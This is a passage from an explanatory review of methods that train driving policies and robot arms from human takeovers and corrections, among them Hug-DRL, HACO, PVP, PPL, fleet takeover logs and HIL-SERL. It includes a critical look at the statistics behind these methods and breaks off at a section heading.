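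Intermittent guidance therefore cut watching time by 70% but steering time by only about 40%. People could intervene in just 30% of the episodes but still controlled 14.9% of all steps, so they were steering about half the time they watched. The time saved was mostly passive supervision. Participants also reported a lower workload, which the preprint puts at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.7 for continuous guidance.

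Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in the cars' performance between intermittent and continuous guidance. In episodes that people guided, average rewards were nearly equal, at 0.07 for intermittent and −0.03 for continuous guidance (p = 0.85). In episodes without human control, the average was higher after continuous guidance, at −0.26 compared with −0.42 (p = 0.064). That p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the gap is about as large as the typical variation between participants. Some of the gap may reflect more experienced teachers, because the continuous sessions came second, after another half hour of practice. Intermittent guidance looks like a good option for the people involved, but this experiment can't show that the cars perform just as well with it.

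### Practised and unpractised teachers

The claim that skill does not matter is based on 20 of the 40 participants. Ten were "proficient", which the paper defines as having practised on the simulator. The other ten were new recruits who had not practised, and five of them had no driving licence. All 20 gave continuous guidance with Hug-DRL. Over the whole of training, the cars averaged a reward of −0.21 with proficient teachers and −0.48 with the others. Wu and colleagues report p = 0.11, call the difference slight and conclude that the method has no specific requirement for proficiency, experience or qualifications.

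A p-value of 0.11 means that if practice made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. It is not the probability that the groups are equal. In small groups, a few unusually good or bad participants can shift the average a lot, so a test often misses a real difference. With ten people per group, a standard test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about four times in five. To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers must decide in advance what gap is small enough to ignore, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

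Wu and colleagues are less cautious about results in their favour. They count Hug-DRL's lead over TD3 on the new roads as evidence that Hug-DRL is better, but that lead also has a p-value of about 0.11 if each success rate comes from 26 drives.

The cars' average rewards had a standard deviation of 0.14 with proficient teachers and 0.17 with the others, so the difference of 0.27 between the two groups is large, at about 1.7 standard deviations. A simple two-group t-test on these published figures gives p ≈ 0.001 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.42 for the advantage of proficient teachers.

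The preprint's supplement explains the discrepancy. The value of 0.11 comes from a test that ranked three groups together: ten cars with proficient teachers, ten with unpractised teachers and ten trained by TD3 with no teacher. This test measures the gap between any two groups against the spread of all 30 results, which the unguided cars widen. The rank gaps in the supplement imply that the proficient teacher's car did better in 89 of the 100 possible pairings of a proficient teacher's car with an unpractised teacher's car. Comparing the two kinds of teacher directly requires only the 20 guided cars, and a rank test on those alone gives p ≈ 0.002.

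The gap also appeared in episodes where nobody intervened, so the proficient teachers' better driving during takeovers doesn't fully explain it. In those episodes, the cars averaged −0.26 with proficient teachers and −0.49 with the others (p ≈ 0.01 in the same kind of t-test).

So the teachers probably mattered, but we can't tell from the experiment which of their qualities made the difference. The proficient group's results come from the ten drivers in the main comparison, when they guided the car continuously. By then they had practised for an hour in total and had each already guided three cars. All of them held a licence, compared with half of the other group. Practice with the controls, driving ability and experience of guiding a learning car could each explain the gap. A cleaner test would be to recruit 20 new people with similar driving experience and choose at random which ten practise.

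The comparison of licensed and unlicensed teachers is cleaner because neither group had practised, but each group had only five people. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference. With groups that small, a t-test would miss a true difference of one standard deviation about seven times in ten, so this result is very weak evidence either way.

The method's design does support a weaker claim, that an unskilled teacher can still be better than none. TD3 explores by adding noise to the policy's current steering angle, so it tries only nearby alternatives and may crash many times before it finds a way round an obstacle. Wu and colleagues argue that even an undesirable human action gives the learner experience that it would take a long time to reach alone. This seems plausible for steering round obstacles, which most adults understand without training, but it may not hold for tasks where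 a novice has no idea what to do.

If the proficient teachers did better because they had practised with the simulator, a company could train other teachers in an hour or so, which would cost far less than hiring professionals. If they did better because they were better drivers, the company would need licensed drivers, who are still plentiful. None of the experiments compared ordinary drivers with professional ones, so they don't show whether a professional would teach the car to drive better.

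### Finding the hours

Even if almost anyone could teach the car, someone would have to be available while it trains. *AEGIS* (2025) criticises the group's methods for needing substantial human demonstrations and people who remain available throughout training. Intermittent guidance reduces the time spent watching, but the 150 guided episodes are spread over the whole session, so the teacher still has to stay nearby or keep coming back. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a study of learning on real vehicles, likewise lists the heavy demands of continuous human oversight among the obstacles to large-scale use.

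The Singapore group tried to reduce people's workload in a second method. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to mimic a participant's actions as they came in. They also stopped the learner from drawing steps from its replay buffer purely at random. It favours human actions with a higher estimated value than the policy's own, so each useful takeover contributes to more updates. Hug-DRL uses the same comparison to set the weight, and in both methods the comparison depends on a value network that is still learning.

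## A simulated car trained from takeovers alone

Hug-DRL learns from takeovers but also needs a hand-written reward. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) dropped the reward in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. Their method, HACO ("human-AI copilot optimization"), learns only from when a person took over a simulated car and what they did with the controls. After about 50 minutes of training under one person's supervision, the car completed 83% of its drives on unfamiliar roads. A car trained on a hand-written reward for a million steps did no better.

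### Three objectives in place of a reward

HACO follows the same takeover rule as HG-DAgger, but its replay buffer stores two actions for every takeover step: what the person did and what the policy would have done. Training changes the policy to maximise the average, over recorded states, of

Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)

Q is a *proxy value*. It replaces an ordinary value function when there are no rewards to add up, and it gives a higher value to the person's action than to the one they rejected. H is the *entropy* of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions. Q_int estimates the penalty for future takeovers.

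On takeover steps, the learner adjusts the proxy value to make this difference as low as possible:

Q(s, policy action) − Q(s, human action)

Suppose the car is drifting toward the right-hand edge. The policy would hold the wheel straight, but the person steers left. Lowering the difference raises the value of steering left and reduces the value of going straight.

Most steps involve no takeover, so the learner also needs a way to value ordinary driving. On every step, it moves the value of the executed action toward

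γ × [Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′ | s′)]

Here a′ is an action that the policy might take in the next state. The target is the usual one, r + γQ(s′, a′), without the reward r and with an entropy bonus scaled by α. As with ordinary value estimates, these updates spread the person's preferences back to earlier steps, when nobody touched the wheel. Li and colleagues added the entropy bonus because a policy that explores too little rarely reaches the states with high proxy values, so the updates have little to spread.

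### The cost of a takeover

The third objective charges the policy for making the person step in. Each action has two parts, steering and acceleration, so it can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. The cost depends on the angle between the policy's arrow and the person's:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between policy action and human action)

Suppose the policy steers right and accelerates, with both controls at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

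- If the person also steers right and accelerates, with both controls at 0.25, the arrows point the same way and the cost is 0.
- If the person steers left at 0.5 and accelerates at 0.5, the arrows are at right angles and the cost is 1.
- If the person steers left and brakes, both at 0.5, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cost is 2.

HACO charges this cost only on the first step of a takeover, because the policy's action at that moment prompted the person to step in. All other steps cost nothing. The learner then estimates future costs in the same way as future rewards:

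Q_int(s, a) = cost + γ × expected Q_int(s′, a′)

A flat penalty of 1 per takeover would be simpler but could punish good actions, because people react late. By the time someone sees that the car is heading for a traffic cone and takes control, the policy may already be steering away. Under the cosine rule, the penalty is close to zero if the policy's arrow and the person's point in nearly the same direction. The penalty doesn't depend on the arrows' length, however, so a takeover that only scales steering and acceleration up or down by the same factor carries no penalty.

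### Results in two simulators

Li and colleagues tested HACO in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road layouts automatically. They used 50 scenes for training and another 50 for testing, with moving traffic, cones and warning triangles as obstacles. During training, a person kept their hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over, but the policies drove alone in the tests.

| Method | Training data | Safety violations in training | Success on test roads |
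|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 steps, on average 8,316 of them human | 30 | 83% |
| SAC, with a reward | 1 million steps | 2,768 | 82% |
| PPO, with a reward | 1 million steps | 24,340 | 69% |
| IWR | 50,000 steps | 77 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 steps | 38 | 4% |
| Behaviour cloning | 36,000 human steps | n/a | 1% |
| Human driver | n/a | n/a | 98% |

SAC (soft actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, trained here with a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions. IWR (intervention weighted regression) is an imitation method that gives takeovers extra weight. IWR and HG-DAgger started with 30,000 steps of recorded human driving, because 10,000 or 20,000 were too few to teach them basic skills. They therefore needed more human time than HACO.

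The recordings contain about 36,000 steps per hour, or ten per second. At that rate, HACO's teacher steered for about 14 minutes of a 50-minute session. SAC's million steps amount to about 28 hours of simulated driving. SAC needed no teacher, but someone had to write its reward function.

HACO had 30 safety violations (collisions) during training and SAC had 2,768. Most of that difference comes from HACO's much shorter training. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had about 1 violation and SAC had 2.8, although SAC's average also includes long stretches by a policy that had already learned to drive. Thirty violations in 50 minutes would still be far too many on a real road. Once trained, the two policies were about equally safe, with 0.79 violations per drive for HACO and 0.73 for SAC. The human driver had 0.16.

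In the CARLA driving simulator, where the policy worked from a top-down image, HACO trained for 8,000 steps in about ten minutes, while PPO trained for 500,000 steps. Each then completed 35% of its drives in a town it had not trained in. HACO had a lower test score for safety violations, at 12 compared with PPO's 81. The test shows that HACO learns from little data, but the low completion rate leaves open whether it can learn to drive well from images.

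### Learning to be rescued

When Li and colleagues removed the takeover cost, the car drove straight toward the edge of the road, and its success fell to zero on the test roads, where there was nobody to steer it back. They trace this failure to the proxy value, which describes the person and the policy driving together. Near the edge, the person takes over and supplies good actions, so driving there can raise the proxy value. A policy that maximises this value alone can therefore force the person to take over all the time.

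With the flat penalty of 1, the car instead stayed at its starting point throughout the tests. Li and colleagues suspect that late takeovers led the learner to treat good actions as faulty.

HACO also worked better when the person took over often and briefly. In another run, the person took over less often but drove for longer each time, and success fell to 39.7%. A teacher therefore can't save effort by waiting until the car is in serious trouble.

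### How well the result holds up

Each run had one human teacher. The main result comes from three runs, but each version with a part removed was run only once, so a different teacher might explain some of the fall from 83% to 39.7%. The two scores of zero are more convincing because the cars' behaviour matches the explanations given for them.

Each session lasted close to an hour, and participants then rested for at least three hours, so one person can complete two sessions in an eight-hour day. Li and colleagues call the participants experts but do not describe their qualifications. The policy learned to drive slowly and to give way too often at junctions, because people usually slow a car down to rescue it.

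HACO did much worse in a later comparison, *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023), whose team included all three of HACO's inventors. With a steering wheel and 40,000 training steps, it reached 35.5% success in MetaDrive, and people controlled 53% of the steps instead of 28%. With a keyboard it reached 13.9%, and with a gamepad it never completed a test drive. Different settings may explain some of the shortfall, since this version learned from batches of 128 records instead of 1,024. Still, a new user of HACO would probably get a success rate below 83%.

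The differences between devices may arise because people tend to push a gamepad's stick as far as it will go, and HACO doesn't limit how highly the learner can value such extreme actions. The control interface can therefore make training worse even when the human knows how to drive.

### Proxy Value Propagation

Peng and colleagues' own method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), gives the learner fixed targets. On each takeover step, it pulls the value of the person's action toward +1 and that of the rejected action toward −1 by minimising

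(Q(s, human action) − 1)² + (Q(s, policy action) + 1)²

HACO's rule on its own always favours a wider gap between the two values. PVP's expression is zero at +1 and −1 and rises to 8 if the values reach +3 and −3, so extreme actions can't push the values up without limit. The values spread back to earlier steps much as they do in HACO. Without this spreading, success in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%.

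PVP has no separate penalty for takeovers, because the −1 already counts against any action that made the person step in. Peng and colleagues considered using rewards of +1 and −1 instead, but an ordinary reward update requires the state that followed the action, which is unknown here because the car never carries out the rejected action. With only the +1 reward for human driving, the policy learned nothing useful however much people helped, because it received the most reward when people constantly had to take over.

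PVP makes two other changes to address problems people noticed while teaching. HACO's cars sometimes lost rare but essential skills, such as accelerating from a standstill, because the policy's own driving filled most of the replay buffer. PVP therefore draws half of every training batch from takeovers. It also removes the randomness from the policy's actions, because people found a jittery car exhausting to watch and correct. In CARLA, a version with random actions needed almost twice as many human steps as standard PVP and completed 20% of its drives, compared with 73% for the standard version.

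In MetaDrive, PVP reached 81% success with a wheel, 86% with a keyboard and 92% with a gamepad, each after 40,000 steps. These figures slightly overstate PVP's performance because Peng and colleagues tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best, both for PVP and for the methods they compared it with.

Five participants also rated the methods from 1 to 5. On stress, where a higher score means a more relaxed teacher, PVP scored 4.7 and HACO 2.3. The older IWR scored 4.5, so PVP's advantage over it is negligible. PVP led more clearly on how well the car followed the teacher's intentions, scoring 4.8 against 4.0 for IWR and 3.0 for HACO.

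PVP made watching more pleasant than HACO did, but no shorter. A MetaDrive session still took about an hour, and Peng and colleagues assume a person who is attentive throughout. Their own theory shows why attention matters so much. It bounds the expected number of unwanted actions during training, with later ones counting for less, by

(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

where κ is the rate at which the person misses an unwanted action, ε is the person's own error rate and ψ is the share of steps the person controls. Suppose κ and ε are both 0.1%, γ is 0.99 and the person steers for 26% of the time, as in the test with a wheel. Missed actions then contribute 0.1 to the bound, and the person's own bad driving contributes 0.026. A skilled driver whose mind wanders could be a worse supervisor than an average driver who pays attention.

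Other researchers have since built on the idea. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) uses a related form of proxy values and reports 83% success in MetaDrive after about an hour. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) adapts PVP to two real robots, which learned within 15 minutes to navigate safely and to follow a person.

### Predictive Preference Learning

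A teacher using HACO or PVP has to guess where the car is about to go. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows the teacher a predicted path on the screen. Once a second, a program calculates where the car would go over the next ten steps if it repeated its current action. A dangerous path appears in red, and the teacher can take over before the car gets there.

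When the person takes over early, the car doesn't reach the dangerous states, so it collects no examples of how to handle them. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) uses the predicted path to fill this gap. Suppose the policy would drive straight into a van and the person steers left. For the current state and the next four states on the predicted path, the program records that steering left is better than going straight, so one step of human steering yields five comparisons.

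The policy learns from these comparisons by minimising

−ln σ(β ln π(human action | s) − β ln π(policy action | s))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is 0.1. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the policy's own probabilities in place of predicted rewards. If the policy considers the two actions equally likely, the loss is 0.69. If it makes the human action 100 times as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. A second term trains the policy to copy the person's actions at the states where they took over. PPL has no value function, and Cai and colleagues class it as imitation learning.

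The person's action may be wrong for the imagined states. A gentle left turn chosen from the car's real position might not be enough four steps closer to the van. Looking further ahead covers more dangerous states but makes the person's action less likely to be right. In MetaDrive, looking four steps ahead worked best.

The following results all come from MetaDrive with human teachers. Peng and colleagues ran the tests in the second and third rows, and Cai and colleagues ran those in the last three.

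| Method | Steps watched | Steps steered by the person | Success on test roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, original test with a wheel | 30,000 | 8,316 (28%) | 83% |
| HACO, later test with a wheel | 40,000 | 21,200 (53%) | 36% |
| PVP with a wheel | 40,000 | 10,300 (26%) | 81% |
| HACO, short session | 10,000 | 6,300 (63%) | 11% |
| PVP, short session | 10,000 | 4,900 (49%) | 46% |
| PPL, short session | 10,000 | 2,900 (29%) | 76% |

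PPL's session took about 12 minutes, which reduced the time spent both steering and watching. PVP used fewer recorded human steps than HACO did in its later test, but the original HACO test used fewer than PVP for about the same success. PPL's teacher still steered for 29% of the session, a share similar to those in the original HACO test and PVP's test with a wheel. PPL needed less labour than those methods because its session was shorter, though it was somewhat less successful. Cai and colleagues mention a session with only about 1,800 human steps, but that was a single run filmed for a demonstration video, so 2,900 is the better guide to the labour involved.

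It is less clear whether the predicted path makes each minute of watching easier. Cai and colleagues say it significantly reduces the mental burden, but they report no questionnaire or other measurement of that burden. The person still has to check a new path every second.

Many of the other tests used a neural network in place of a human teacher. In these tests, PPL reached 81% in MetaDrive, compared with 42% when the policy only copied the takeovers and learned nothing from the predicted states. The network is useful for such comparisons, but it had trained for 20 million steps on a reward, which learning from takeovers is supposed to make unnecessary.

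### Who can teach, and who has to watch

Peng et al. and Cai et al. each recruited five students with driving licences and experience of video games. The students practised until they had completed at least ten successful drives. They were ordinary drivers who had learned to use the interface, a modest kind of expertise that many people could match after some practice. Neither team compared them with beginners.

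Both teams also assume that the person's corrections are right. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024) object in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* that even experts get tired or distracted, and that nobody can guarantee every participant's driving ability. Their method compares the person's action with the one a standard traffic model would take, and executes whichever has the higher estimated value. Like Hug-DRL's filter, this check depends on value estimates that the system is still learning.

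The policy would have to ask for help if people were to stop watching it constantly. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), by the same three researchers as PPL, trains a system to predict when a person would have stepped in and to request help at those moments. Unlike a fixed uncertainty threshold, it adapts as the policy improves. But a person who waits for a request can't prevent a mistake that the system fails to predict, and Peng and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous for someone in a real car.

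## Learning from drivers who take over real cars

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, published four years before HACO, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used a safety driver's takeovers to teach a real car to follow a lane. The car, a Renault Twizy, was fitted with a single camera. At every step it received a reward equal to its forward speed, and the episode ended when the driver took control, so it learned to drive as far as possible before a takeover. The researchers didn't have to write a formula for good driving, and the algorithm didn't learn from how the driver steered after taking over.

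### Fifteen minutes on a private road

The team, from the self-driving company Wayve, used a 250-metre stretch of private road and limited the car to 10 km/h. Its best policy, which used an extra network to compress each camera image, drove the whole stretch without a takeover after 11 training episodes. Those episodes contained 195.5 metres of driving and took 15 minutes. The best policy without compression trained for 37 minutes and still needed one takeover. A car that drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers, so the road required some steering.

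These are the best results for each version, on the same short road the car had trained on. The researchers had already tuned the algorithm's settings in a simulator. The experiment showed that reinforcement learning could work on a full-sized car, but the test conditions were very different from ordinary traffic.

After each takeover, the driver steered the car back to the middle of the lane, which took about 10 seconds, while the computer spent about 25 seconds updating the networks. If an episode had ended for a reason unrelated to the car's driving, such as someone else wanting to use the road, the driver could press "undo" to restore the networks to their state before the episode.

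Kendall and colleagues expected the training signal to weaken as the car improved, because takeovers would become rarer. They also noted that a car rewarded only for distance might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn in Britain.

Later work has trained other real vehicles online, with different safeguards. In *From Learning to Mastery*, the vehicle drove almost at random for the first 10,000 steps and needed frequent takeovers, but completed its route alone by 80,000 steps. *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) starts training an unmanned ground vehicle from 24 human demonstrations and uses a safety controller to protect it while it learns.

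### Why takeover logs mislead

Production cars generate far more takeovers than an experiment with one vehicle. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In each car, a network uses seven cameras and laser scanners to produce a driving plan, and a driver or safety tester supervises. When that person takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. After removing faulty recordings, the team had 11,162 segments with 4,011,830 usable frames, from up to 186 hours of driving.

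The simplest way to use these recordings is to train the network to copy them, but drivers often act late. The network plans six seconds ahead. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second toward a street cleaner, and the driver takes over and swerves at the last moment. A six-second path that begins three seconds before the takeover contains 30 metres of driving straight at the cleaner, then three seconds of swerving. A network that copies this path learns to swerve as late as the driver did.

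Drivers also take over when the network's plan is sound. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites a study of everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers were voluntary adjustments to suit the driver's wishes. *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* reports a survey of people who use partial automation, in which 76% said they switched it off when they did not trust it, and 68% when driving was fun. If the network copies such a takeover, it may unlearn a good manoeuvre.

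Ordinary drivers have no undo button, and the recordings do not include their reasons for taking over. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that there is little research on why people switch off Tesla's driver assistance systems, and that most studies of takeovers rely on vehicle data rather than drivers' own accounts.

### Correcting the correction

Ren and colleagues use the recordings to build better training targets, in five steps:

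1. **Shift the driver's correction earlier.** A program makes five copies of the recorded path, in which the correction begins between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds sooner.
2. **Vary the network's own plans.** The network proposes 32 plans for each moment. The program makes three variants of each by randomly stretching or shrinking its forward and sideways distances, typically by up to about 30%.
3. **Score the candidates.** A second network, the scorer, gives each path a number for how desirable it is in that scene.
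4. **Replace some targets.** In the six seconds before a takeover, the best candidate replaces the recorded path if its score is more than 0.1 higher. Everywhere else, the recorded path remains the target.
5. **Retrain the planner.** The part of the driving network that proposes and selects plans trains on the new targets, and the rest stays unchanged.

The shift uses a simple formula. If p(s) is the recorded position s seconds after the plan begins, and Δ is the size of the shift, then

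shifted position at time s = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

Subtracting p(Δ) makes the new path start at the car's current position. In the street-cleaner example, a shift of two seconds makes the car swerve after one second instead of three, and 20 metres sooner along the road, where there may be a kerb or a parked car. In two of the paper's four illustrated scenes, some shifted paths left the drivable area.

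The variants provide alternatives for such scenes and for unnecessary takeovers. On a straight road, shrinking a 60-metre plan to 42 metres slows the car without changing its route.

The scorer learns differently from ordinary driving and from the seconds before a takeover. In ordinary driving, and after the driver has taken control, it learns to prefer the candidate closest to the path that the car actually followed. In the six seconds before a takeover, that lesson has only a tenth of its usual weight, and the scorer also minimises

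loss = ln(1 + exp(S_recorded − S_others))

S_recorded is the score of the recorded path, and S_others is a kind of average over the other candidates' scores. If the two are 2 and 1, the loss is 1.31, and it falls to 0.31 if the recorded path's score falls to 0. This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison in which the average alternative beats the recorded path. Nobody has to judge the individual alternatives, most of which no car ever drove.

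The method treats the recorded path as the worse option, even though its last few seconds may include the driver's own correction. It therefore relies heavily on the timing of the takeover and treats the driver's steering as one suggestion among many. It also counts the software's driving as good until six seconds before a takeover, so if a driver doesn't notice a near miss, the scorer may learn to favour the path that caused it.

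### Why a carmaker would train offline

This method is offline preference learning followed by *distillation*, which here means training the driving network to reproduce the targets the scorer selected. It is not online reinforcement learning. The car does not experiment on the road, and the method has no value function.

Carmakers have good reasons to prefer offline training. An online learner changes while it is driving, so it exposes passengers and other road users to untested behaviour. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, warn that online trial and error also wastes computing on dangerous or irrelevant situations. With offline training, engineers can test one new version before sending it to the whole fleet as an over-the-air update. Ren and colleagues emphasise that their method uses existing logs and needs no additional manual labelling of paths. The scorer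 stays at the data centre, so the updated network needs no extra computing power in the car.

### Results in reconstructed scenes

The researchers tested the updated network in scenes reconstructed from takeover logs that they had kept out of training. Their simulator uses 4D Gaussian splatting, a technique that builds a moving three-dimensional scene from recorded sensor data and renders it from new viewpoints. The tests were *closed-loop*, meaning that the car's plan determined its next position and therefore its next camera images. The success rates in the table were all measured in the same 587 simulated scenes, not on real roads.

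| What the planner learned from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (the network already in the cars) | 70.87% |
| Recorded paths adjusted by a conventional optimiser | 71.89% |
| The network's own plans, chosen by a scorer | 73.42% |
| Candidates chosen by fixed rules | 75.13% |
| Recorded paths (direct imitation) | 75.30% |
| Direct training to raise the scorer's marks | 77.34% |
| The full method | 81.60% |

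The full method completed 37 more scenes than direct imitation, which completed 26 more than the original network. A simple test that treats the scenes as separate samples gives p ≈ 0.01 for the gap between the full method and direct imitation. Imperfect corrections are therefore useful even when the network just copies them, and choosing better targets seems to help further.

The size of that extra gain is less certain. In a separate comparison on 594 scenes, the full method succeeded in 81.48%. Success fell to 75.93% with three shifted corrections instead of five, and to 73.23% without the random variants. Both results are close to or below that of direct imitation, so the advantage depends on the settings. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmark they used for the main result, so 81.60% is probably somewhat optimistic. They also report a single success rate for each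 method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The improvement was largest on left turns across oncoming traffic, where success rose from 42.55% to 72.34%. When the car had to pass an obstacle with traffic coming the other way, it still failed in about half the scenes.

In the simulator, other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so a driver behind can't respond when the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording. The checks the paper names cover valid plans and collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, but not whether the car took the correct turning, although navigation problems caused the largest share of the original takeovers (35.8%).

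### What a takeover supplies in other methods

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a takeover mainly as a sign that something went wrong earlier. The team, from Tsinghua University, the ride-hailing company Didi and the University of Michigan, analysed 2,843 takeovers from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. For each one, a program searches the preceding seconds for the first moment when another road user did something very unlikely given the policy's past experience. If it finds none, it classes the takeover as casual and discards it.

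Otherwise, the policy trains in a simulator by reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward. Sometimes the simulator replays the unusual behaviour, such as a cyclist rushing across a junction. At other times the cyclist reacts to the car from the start, so the dangerous move may never happen. This variety helps the policy handle the danger without driving too cautiously around every cyclist.

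Zhou and colleagues tested the method on reconstructed cases of people rushing across the road and of vehicles cutting in. It passed 82% of the pedestrian tests and 81% of the cut-in tests, compared with 55% and 58% for a policy trained on plain replays of the recordings. When practice began at the moment of takeover, the policy barely improved, which supports the view that the important mistake usually comes earlier.

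The evidence that the program can filter out casual takeovers is weaker. It correctly dismissed 92.5% of 2,400 examples, but these were frames of normal driving that the researchers treated as casual takeovers. The program also detects only unusual behaviour by other road users. If a driver intervened because the car was about to miss its exit, the program would probably dismiss the takeover as casual.

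In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) use a rule-based program in the CARLA simulator as the expert instead of a human driver because, they point out, researchers lack openly available takeover data. The program knows the exact position of every vehicle and takes control for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs too much from the policy's. The policy first imitates the program's actions and then learns to prefer them to its own. Over several rounds, the policy's success rate rose from 25.35% to 40.83%, compared with 83.49% for the program.

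TakeAD's takeovers came from a program that follows fixed rules, so its results are weak evidence about logs from human drivers, who sometimes take over because they enjoy driving. Ren and colleagues tried a similar approach on their own data, with a scorer trained to rank the recorded path above the network's plan. Its success rate was 76.31%, compared with 81.39% for their full method on the same 591 scenes. Treating the driver's path as the right answer seems to be a mistake when drivers react late.

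| Method | Who takes over | What the takeover supplies | How the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | A safety driver on a private road | The end of an episode | Online reinforcement learning in the car |
| Zhou and colleagues | Drivers supervising test vehicles | A failure to trace back to its cause | Reinforcement learning in a simulator |
| Liu and colleagues | A program in a simulator | Actions to imitate and prefer | Imitation, then preference learning |
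| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and safety testers in production cars | The timing of a failure and a possible correction | Offline preference learning and distillation |

Other researchers have reduced the person's role in similar ways. In *DTCCL* (2025), a takeover on an autonomous bus triggers software that generates safe and unsafe variations of the scene and updates the policy without human supervision. Gao and colleagues use the same kind of program as TakeAD, but also label the last second before each takeover with a written warning, so the policy learns to react sooner.

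### Who bears the cost

For a carmaker, corrections from a supervised fleet seem almost free, because someone has to watch the road anyway and the car records what they do. The work takes only ordinary driving skill and uses familiar controls, so nobody needs to learn a simulator or a robot's joystick. However, the logs mix customers with safety testers, and Ren and colleagues do not compare the two groups, so it is unclear whether trained testers provide more useful corrections.

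Much of the labour happens outside the takeovers. People have to supervise the car, though Ren and colleagues do not report how many hours this took or how many drivers took part. Engineers also have to build the systems that collect and filter the recordings. Automatic learning can still save engineers work, because otherwise they would have to fix failures one by one. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) warn in *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case* that such manual fixes burden engineers and may conflict with the car's other functions.

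Collecting takeovers on real roads also puts people at physical risk. A late takeover that would only produce a failed episode in a simulator can injure the driver or someone who never agreed to take part. In one recorded scene, a sanitation worker walked into a car's path. Offline training removes the danger of deliberate exploration, but the deployed network still has to make mistakes in traffic to produce the data for training.

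Each new correction also takes more driving to collect as the cars improve. A fleet with one takeover every 10 kilometres would collect 11,162 takeovers in about 112,000 kilometres. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 kilometres between takeovers for autonomous vehicles in the United States. At that rate, collecting the same number would take about 525 million kilometres of supervised driving.

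## HIL-SERL: robot arms that learn precise tasks with an operator at hand

Few people have ever steered a robot arm, whereas a driver who takes over a car already knows its controls. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL ("human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning"). In this system, an operator with a hand controller corrects an arm while it learns a task, such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard. It extends the group's earlier system, SERL, which used demonstrations but no corrections. The arms learned almost every task within two and a half hours and then succeeded in every test. Other teams have rerun the method on their own tasks, usually with much worse results. The figures for HIL-SERL below come from the 2024 preprint; *Science Robotics* published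 the journal version in 2025.

### From demonstrations to a trained policy

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task, in five steps:

1. **Teach a program to recognise success.** The operator moves the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that they push and twist in the direction the arm should go, and presses a button when the task is complete. This takes about five minutes and yields roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of unfinished work. A network trained on the images then supplies the reward: a positive number when the task looks complete and zero otherwise. Its accuracy was between 95% and 99%.
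2. **Record demonstrations.** The operator performs the task 20 to 30 times, and the recordings go into a demonstration buffer.
3. **Let the robot practise.** Ten times a second, the policy chooses a movement from camera images and readings such as the arm's position, speed and forces. Each step goes into a second buffer. For tasks that involve contact, the controller limits how hard the arm can press, so random movements are unlikely to break anything.
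4. **Learn from both buffers.** The learner draws half of every training batch from each buffer. It then updates its value estimates and policy in the usual way. The algorithm is *off-policy*, which means that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen, including a person's.
5. **Correct mistakes.** When the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over, moves it to a better position and lets go. The corrections go into both buffers, but the policy's own steps go only into the practice buffer.

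Storing corrections in both buffers means they are sampled more often during training. Twenty demonstrations of about 10 seconds each contain 2,000 steps, while the memory-card robot practised for 32,000. Since each buffer supplies half of the batch, a demonstration step is sampled about 16 times as often as a practice step by the end of training. The exact ratio depends on how many corrections the operator adds.

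The operator also has to correct the robot in the right way. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the learner's value estimates too high, especially early in training. As with HACO's car at the edge of the road, the learner comes to rate bad situations highly if a rescue always follows them. Yet the researchers also describe giving long corrections at the start, when the policy is still poor, and shorter ones later. They don't say how long is too long, so the operator needs some understanding of how the robot learns, as well as the ability to control the arm.

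### Why the robot can become faster than its teacher

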